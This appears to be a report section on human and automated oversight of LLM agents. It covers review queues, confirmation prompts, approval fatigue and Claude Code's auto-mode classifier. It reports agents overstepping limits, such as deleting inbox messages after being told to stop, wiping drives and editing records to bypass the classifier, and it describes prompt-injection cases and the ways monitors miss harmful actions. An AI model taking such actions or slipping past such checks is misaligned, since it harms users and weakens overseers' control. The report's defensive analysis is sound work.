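Saketos and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the backlog. Their rule sends a case to an expert only when the expected cost of a model error exceeds the cost of a review, including the cost of delaying later cases. For example, 340 waiting requests would take the 17 reviewers an hour to clear. If an hour's delay costs 5 per request, the effective cost of a review doubles to 10. With perfect reviewers, the band would then run from 0.01 to 0.5 instead of from 0.005 to 0.75.

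In their test on medical questions, this adjustment made no difference when experts kept up with the queue but a large one when they fell behind. Their system accepts the model's answer if the queue is full. That would be dangerous for refunds, because an attacker could fill the queue with borderline requests and then send a fraudulent one. When the company's queue is full, risky actions should wait or fail.

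### What reviewers see and decide

A reviewer who sees only the user's message can do little more than the classifier did. For a refund, the review screen should also show the exact action the model proposes, the order and delivery records, the customer's recent refunds and the relevant rule. For a suspected injection, it should show the retrieved text, including any text that is white or hidden, with links disabled.

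According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), language models may give inconsistent final verdicts but are good at identifying problem passages and relevant policy clauses. The company could use a model to highlight these passages and clauses for the reviewer. An injection could mislead this model too, so the reviewer also needs the original text.

Reviewers need the knowledge and authority to decide, and should have no stake in the outcome. The insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted, for example, should not be able to send the request to a friend on the same team. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the rules don't cover to improve the policy.

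Each kind of request also needs a time limit and a default if nobody answers. The company might start with these:

| Held request | Reviewer | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a sensitive document | The document's owner | 15 minutes | Give an answer without the sensitive part |
| Document with a suspected injection | Security analyst | 1 hour | Leave the document out and continue |
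| Disputed refund | Fraud specialist with access to delivery records | 4 working hours | Pay nothing yet, and alert a supervisor |
| Change of bank details | Finance employee who calls the supplier on a known number | 1 working day | Keep the old details and close the request |

None of these defaults lets a risky action through. The application should tell the user that the request is waiting and when to expect an answer, but not reveal the score or the rule that triggered the review.

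Reviewers also need written criteria for when to alert someone outside the company. OpenAI uses automated systems to find possible violations and staff to review some of them, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. In June 2025 it banned the account of a person whom police later named as the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. It had not referred the account to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff had discussed a referral but decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold of "imminent and credible risk", according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The automated system had found the account, so whether the police were alerted depended on that threshold and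 how staff applied it.

Faulkner and colleagues note that contracts and data-handling promises can prevent people from reading requests. If software may still read the text, a stronger model can replace the human reviewer, but some arrangements forbid this too. The researchers also tested estimators that received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each request. At a 10% error rate, these could accept 14.4% of one guard's verdicts and under 2% of the other two guards'. Where human review is allowed, the company should remove personal details the reviewer doesn't need, log who opens each request and delete the copy after a set period. A question about an employee's health should never reach that employee's manager.

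Review can also burden some users more than others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that selective classifiers may defer disproportionately on certain groups. If the classifier assigns lower confidence to messages in imperfect English, the people who write them will wait longer for refunds. The company can check for this by comparing how often it holds harmless requests in each language.

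### SafeGPT: automated repair before review

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that sends a case to a person only after automated repair has failed. The system is designed for employees who might paste confidential data into an LLM. On the input side, it blocks high-risk content, asks the user to confirm medium-risk content and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. In one example, an engineer pastes an error message that contains a live access key. SafeGPT blocks the message and explains why, then accepts it once the engineer has replaced the key.

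SafeGPT uses human review on the output side. If classifiers find biased content or a policy violation in the model's answer, SafeGPT rephrases the answer or generates a new one under tighter constraints. It sends the case to a reviewer only if this doesn't fix the problem.

The company could follow the same sequence for a draft email that contains another customer's account number, because software can remove the number. A disputed refund should go straight to review, because rewording cannot establish whether the parcel broke. The application should also record successful repairs, or reviewers may never learn that someone has triggered 50 in a day.

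The published results give little reason to copy SafeGPT's detectors. All three test sets are synthetic. On the one that simulates company work, SafeGPT caught 68.2% of unsafe prompts and flagged 78.6% of safe ones. Simple keyword blocking did better, catching every unsafe prompt and flagging 50% of safe ones. The percentages imply a test of only 22 unsafe and 28 safe prompts. The paper's headline figures, which include a false positive rate below 12%, don't match its results tables. The paper also doesn't report how many cases reached reviewers or how accurately those reviewers decided.

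### Using decisions to improve the classifier

Reviewers' decisions give the company labelled examples from its own traffic. SafeGPT is designed to adjust its detection thresholds after false positives, and to add new terms and update its classifiers after misses. For this to work, reviewers have to record a reason as well as a verdict. If a reviewer writes "Approved: courier photo shows damage", the approval relied on evidence the classifier never had, so retraining the classifier to pass similar messages would be a mistake.

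These labels cover only the requests that went to review. Suppose the model was right about the first five reviewed requests of some kind. If the company takes this as proof of perfect accuracy, it will stop reviewing that kind of request and never find out that it was wrong. Five correct verdicts out of five are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To avoid stopping too early, Saketos and colleagues use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so their system keeps sending cases to experts until it has enough evidence.

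Reviewers' mistakes also end up in the training data. A second person should judge a sample of cases without seeing the first decision, and the company should settle disagreements before retraining. It should keep some of the settled cases out of training and use them for later tests.

### How accurate reviewers are

There is little direct evidence on how accurately people review requests to LLM applications. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Bachar and colleagues count every error sent to a person as caught. Most cases in a review queue are difficult, so reviewers are likely to disagree, as Ferrao and colleagues' annotators did.

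*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides the closest measured evidence. People and an AI system rated the factual accuracy of text, and people with AI assistance did better than people without it, but not as well as the AI alone. The best results came from accepting the AI's rating when it was confident and giving the other cases to people with AI assistance. This supports using a review band, although the researchers did not use separate data to set the confidence threshold, and nobody was trying to deceive the raters.

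Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. In a review queue, it would lead reviewers to approve a request because the classifier gave it a low score. If they always followed the score, review would add delay but no protection. Poorly designed assistance can also make people rely on the AI too little, as one form of help did in the same study, without making raters more accurate.

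Security teams face a similar task when they sort alerts about possible break-ins. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, survey 119 publications on using AI to reduce the resulting overload, known as alert fatigue. Controlled tests of how AI output affects analysts seem harder to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 40 participants on whether better-presented confidence scores improve their decisions, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints.

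The company will therefore have to measure its own reviewers. It can mix known attacks and harmless lookalikes into the queue and count the mistakes. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted attacks, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Under the earlier costs, review becomes worthwhile at a catch rate of about 25%, well below that range. To measure automation bias, the company can show the classifier's score for a random half of the planted cases and hide it for the rest. If reviewers miss more low-scoring attacks when they can see the score, the screen should hide it until they record a first judgement.

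### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, human oversight is a legal requirement for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

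- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for these people, so a company that relies on them still has to test how well they catch errors.

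These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the current dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

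The company assistant is probably not in the high-risk category as long as it only answers questions and pays refunds. That could change if the company also used it to screen job applicants.

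## Asking the user to confirm risky actions

A trained reviewer takes minutes over each case and the company can afford only so many reviewers, whereas the user is already there and can answer a confirmation prompt in seconds. But the user is usually busy with something else, has no training in spotting attacks and wants the task finished. The company should therefore ask for confirmation only for the few actions where a mistake would do real damage and the user could notice it.

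### Which actions deserve a prompt

An action may be worth confirming with the user if it can't be undone, costs money, will be seen by outsiders or involves other people's data. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used four similar categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

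Prompting for everything else as well makes people approve without looking. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that agents read data without approval, get one person's approval for low-risk changes, and face stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The company might go further and drop the prompt wherever it can make the action reversible:

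| Action | What the application does |
|---|---|
| Look up the user's own order | Runs it |
| Draft a reply | Runs it, since the user can discard the draft |
| Delete an old record | Hides the record at once and erases it after 30 days |
| Refund up to $50 | Waits an hour before paying, so that the user can cancel |
| Refund more than $50 | Asks the user to confirm |
| Send a customer's details outside the company | Checks permissions, then asks the user to confirm |
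| Change a supplier's bank details | Sends it to the finance employee who calls the supplier |

Developers can decide in advance whether most actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent from Microsoft whose developers label every action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could do anything, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. AWS warns against leaving the final decision to a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent. The company assistant can mostly avoid this problem because a refund tool, unlike a button on a web page, does only one thing.

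The strongest argument for undo is the damage agents have already done. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports described confirmed harm and others security flaws. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Where the researchers could tell what happened afterwards, 40% of cases caused permanent loss, 29% took a lot of work to repair and 31% were easy to reverse.

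Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. People are more likely to report damage than uneventful sessions, so these counts can't show how often agents damage files.

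Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It requires approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a password, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The one-hour delay on small refunds applies the same idea to money.

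### Pausing the tool call

The software that runs the tools has to block risky actions until the user confirms them, because telling the model to ask first is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

Suppose a support employee asks the assistant to refund a broken lamp. The order contains the lamp, at $24, and a desk, at $180. The model misreads the request and tries to refund the whole order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its toolkit for building agents handles such a call, and the company could follow the same steps:

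1. The model proposes a call to the refund tool, with the order number, an amount of $204 and the customer's card as its arguments.
2. The software checks whether this call needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the rule can depend on the arguments, so the company can require approval only above $50.
3. The software records the pending call instead of running it, and saves the state of the task.
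4. The application shows the call to the employee and records the decision.
5. The software resumes the task from the saved state. If the employee approved, the tool runs. If not, the model receives the rejection, with a message such as "refund the lamp only", and can propose $24 instead.

The saved state lets the employee answer hours later without starting again. If nobody answers in time, the action should not run.

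The approval must apply only to the exact call that the employee saw. Otherwise, the model could read a malicious email during the pause and change the card or the amount. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the rules for payment companies, provides a precedent. It requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the approval code work only for that combination. The European Banking Authority notes that the rule doesn't specify how to identify the payee, which could be by account number.

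The company can store the order number, amount and destination account with each approval and compare them with the tool call just before it runs. Any difference should trigger a new confirmation request. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) proposes also tying each approval to a person, agent, session and expiry time, but cautions that a command can have different side effects even if its text is exactly the same.

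Convenience features can undo this protection. OpenAI's toolkit lets an application approve a tool for the rest of a run. If the employee chose that option for one refund, they would also approve every later refund in the run, whatever the amount. The company should therefore not offer the option for payments.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many prompts to approve them without reading them. People did this long before agents asked for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. But Akhawe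 and Felt found in 2013 that the design of a browser security warning strongly affected whether it worked.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people check an AI agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured.

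Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved the prompt. They gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
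| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

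These figures come from an artificial setting. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue alone, since testers who click through quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The results are good evidence that people miss obvious dangers, but they don't show how much legitimate work the classifier would interrupt. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

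Real use shows signs of the same problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. They may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, though the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

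Some users remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In the same company's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were bad. The plan rejections show that users often engage with a proposal when it describes the work as a whole, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

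People approve harmful or unwanted actions even when they see only a few prompts, so fatigue can't explain every bad approval. Yan had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or deny each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40.3% of the time. The highest approval rate was 88%, for letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. About 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some participants probably liked the extra help, and none risked anything real.

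The company can use a cost rule to choose which prompts to keep. If a prompt costs *C*, the action has a probability *q* of being a mistake that costs *M*, and the user catches a share *h* of mistakes, the prompt is worthwhile when *qhM* > *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.5, the same as for a clarifying question. The testers' catch rates may not apply to the company's staff, but they illustrate the effect:

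| Action | Mistake rate that justifies a prompt, if users catch 17% | The same, if users catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund, with a loss of 30 | 10% | 33% |
| Disclosure of customer data, with a loss of 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Unnecessary prompts also make the important ones less effective. If 1% of disclosures are mistakes, each disclosure carries an expected loss of 100. A prompt saves 17 of that at the higher catch rate but only 5 at the lower one. So if prompts for small refunds tire employees out, the company loses an average of 12 more per disclosure. Even at the higher rate, most mistakes get through, so the application still has to rely mainly on permissions and limits in ordinary software. An attacker may also flood an approver with requests, hoping that one is approved, so the application should limit repeated prompts.

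### Showing the consequences

A confirmation prompt can also fail because the danger isn't visible in the action itself. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Sending it would break the user's rule, but the request looks safe because the user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the file name is ordinary. Only the agent's earlier steps show that the file contains the full rows.

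The company assistant could break a rule in the same way without any attack. If an employee may give a customer at most $100 in compensation, three $40 refunds are each within the limit but together exceed it.

A study published in November 2026 tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each version went to 20 people, who each judged six safe proposals and six that broke the user's rules, for 960 decisions in total. The plainest version briefly described the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps in order. The fourth, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put the user's instruction first and stated the combined effect of the steps. For the invoices, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice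 rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

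People approved unsafe actions less than half as often with the ledger as with the plainest prompt, but they took twice as long to decide and found the work more demanding. About three-quarters of the reduction came from adding information. There is only weak evidence that organising that information as a ledger also helps. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The difference in safe approvals was just as uncertain, so the ledger may also have made people reject more legitimate work.

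The ledger made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, possibly because one sentence couldn't convey the whole chain. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals whether they saw the ledger or the log. The ledger also depends on software that correctly tracks which files came from which. In a separate test, that software flagged 107 of 120 violations, so a user relying on it would sometimes see a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

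Catch rates would probably be lower in daily use. Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe proposals, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but half of the proposals the volunteers saw were unsafe, and the volunteers had no other job than to judge them. An employee who sees one bad refund in several hundred has much less reason to read closely. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

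The extra reading time also limits how widely the company can use detailed prompts. At 33 seconds each, 20 prompts a day would take an employee 11 minutes, but 200 would take almost two hours, and most people would stop reading long before then. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people using agents that an attacker had turned against them. Their paper, *Are You Sure?*, reached the compatible conclusion that effective warnings should interrupt the work and take little effort to verify.

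### When to ask

For a long task, developers need to decide when the agent should ask for confirmation as well as what it should ask. Asking after every step would be tedious, but asking only at the end could waste a lot of work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With an extra check after step 5, it has to redo four. But if step 9 goes wrong, the user finds nothing at the earlier check, which only adds time.

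*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into a method for choosing when to ask. For each possible checkpoint, the method adds the time the user needs to check the work to the expected time lost to errors. It calculates the expected loss by multiplying, for each step where the agent might first go wrong, the probability of that error by the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the work. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise total time.

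The researchers tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the chosen checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 with the single check, a saving of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. As the ten-step example suggests, the benefit depended on where the error occurred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

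This experiment measured time rather than safety. The agent could redo any step it got wrong, so under this method it could make sense to postpone a check until after a payment that nobody could recover. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

The results support having the company assistant confirm the goal with the user before a long task starts, and ask for confirmation again immediately before any action it can't undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, also recommends confirming the goal and scope at the start instead of relying only on approvals along the way. If an employee asks the assistant to process 30 damaged-goods claims, it should first show which orders it has selected and how it will calculate the refunds. The employee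 can then correct a misunderstanding once instead of in 30 separate prompts. Approving the plan should not authorise the larger refunds, because their amounts may change as the assistant reads the claims.

### A prompt for the refund

The employee who wanted to refund a lamp might see a prompt such as "Allow the refund tool to run on order 48213?" Nothing in it reveals that the model is about to refund a desk as well. A better prompt would use the four principles behind the ledger, which are to repeat the user's instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect and let the user check the evidence:

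| Part of the prompt | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | You asked: "Refund the broken lamp." |
| Exact action | Refund $204.00 to the card ending 4417, for order 48213 |
| Combined effect | This refunds the lamp ($24.00) and the desk ($180.00). Earlier refunds on this order: none. |
| Evidence | Open the order. Open the customer's message. No delivery photo found. |
| Reversibility | The company can't take the money back without the customer's agreement. |
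| Choices | Refund $204.00 / Change the refund / Cancel |

The employee can spot the mistake by comparing the first and third lines, without knowing how the tool works. The prompt also shows that there is no delivery photo, so that the employee doesn't assume someone has checked one.

Ordinary software, not the model, should fill in the confirmation prompt from the pending tool call and the company's records. A model that had misread the request would probably describe the refund in the same mistaken way, and an injected instruction could make it describe a harmful payment as routine. The customer's words should appear only behind the link to the message, with a label identifying the sender.

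The button's label includes the amount because a button marked "OK" would look the same on every prompt and encourage the automatic acceptance that Böhme and Köpsell observed. The "Change the refund" option also matters because an employee who can only accept or cancel may accept a slightly wrong refund to save time. No published test has measured the effect of these choices, so the company should compare versions before settling on one.

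If software can establish that a refund breaks a rule, it should block the refund instead of asking the employee to confirm it. Confirmation prompts are for cases that depend on what the employee meant, such as whether "the broken lamp" was the only item to refund. Disputed or unusually large refunds still need a second person's approval, because a dishonest employee would confirm the $204 refund.

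The company also needs to know whether employees read the prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to respond and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If employees approve all 20 planted mistakes, they probably catch fewer than 14% of mistakes overall. The assistant would then be making those refunds more or less on its own, even if company policy requires human approval.

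## Replacing confirmation prompts with automated review or standing rules

If employees approve almost every confirmation prompt, a company can replace the prompts for routine decisions with automated review or standing rules. In automated review, a model approves or blocks each action in the user's place. Standing rules settle in advance how to treat every action of a certain kind. The best-documented automated review is Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for paid testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the feature, released in March 2026, as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks altogether.

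### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design:

1. Fixed rules pass the safest actions. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file.
2. A fast filter screens everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that writes one token to allow or block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
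3. If the filter flags an action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the model still decides to block, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out because an agent about to overstep might sway the verdict by writing, for example, that the user "implicitly approved this earlier". The classifier doesn't read tool results either, because they can contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans the results and adds a warning to suspicious ones before the agent reads them. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to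 send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, but this made it worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls as input, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A weakness of the chosen design is that the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up an ID or invented it, for example when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123.

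### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the two classifier stages on tool calls from its own employees and on synthetic attempts to leak data. The overeager actions in the table are real cases in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised.

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
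|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much is lost when a harmless action is blocked. The company's invented figures put the loss at 20 for a wrongful block and 1,000 for a harmful action. With those figures, the reasoning stage is worthwhile as long as there are no more than about 156 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. But if the agent usually recovers by trying another approach, the loss from a wrongful block might be only 0.5. The limit then falls to about four per 10,000, and above that the strict filter alone is better.

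The 17% miss rate reflects about nine missed actions, so the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the test actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for later actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The company assistant could make the same mistake by refunding every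 recent order after an employee wrote "sort this customer out".

Returning control after repeated blocks gives only limited protection against these misses. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier tends to classify similar commands the same way.

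Even a specific request can have harmful side effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed the command, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running a command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and giving the approver a short report of the command's effects. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. With the report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task.

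### Anthropic's evidence from August 2026

Anthropic published more evidence when it made auto mode the default for most plans. Anthropic carried out, arranged or commissioned all of this work.

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm included damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

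This comparison favours auto mode but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged twice as many minor incidents in auto mode, for example, the share of serious ones would fall by about half with no gain in safety. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded.

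Apollo Research, a UK safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence because it shows the changes did more than block known examples.

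Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with the automated review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.0% succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI released a newer version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

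The zero is weak evidence of auto mode's own effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with permission checks turned off, which left auto mode few successes to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would withstand attacks tuned against it. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation, and suggested a malicious third-party software package as one attack to consider.

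### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher miss rate of 81%. Their test, AmPermBench, gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was permitted to change. A model compared the agent's actions with the list, and a human checker agreed with the model's labels on 44 of 50 actions.

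| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the high miss rate comes from auto mode's rule for file edits. In the test environment, the records of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the records directly, and auto mode let the edits through without a check. Version control is a poor safeguard when changing a file can cancel a colleague's job. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, edits in the working folder still skip the classifier unless they affect certain protected files. The company assistant should check every way it can change a refund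 record, including direct edits to the database.

The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic collected accidental overreach from ordinary work, whereas their own test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier tended to scrutinise commands aimed at several targets more closely than a precise command against one wrong target. Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. Agents safely completed 32.8% of tasks with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

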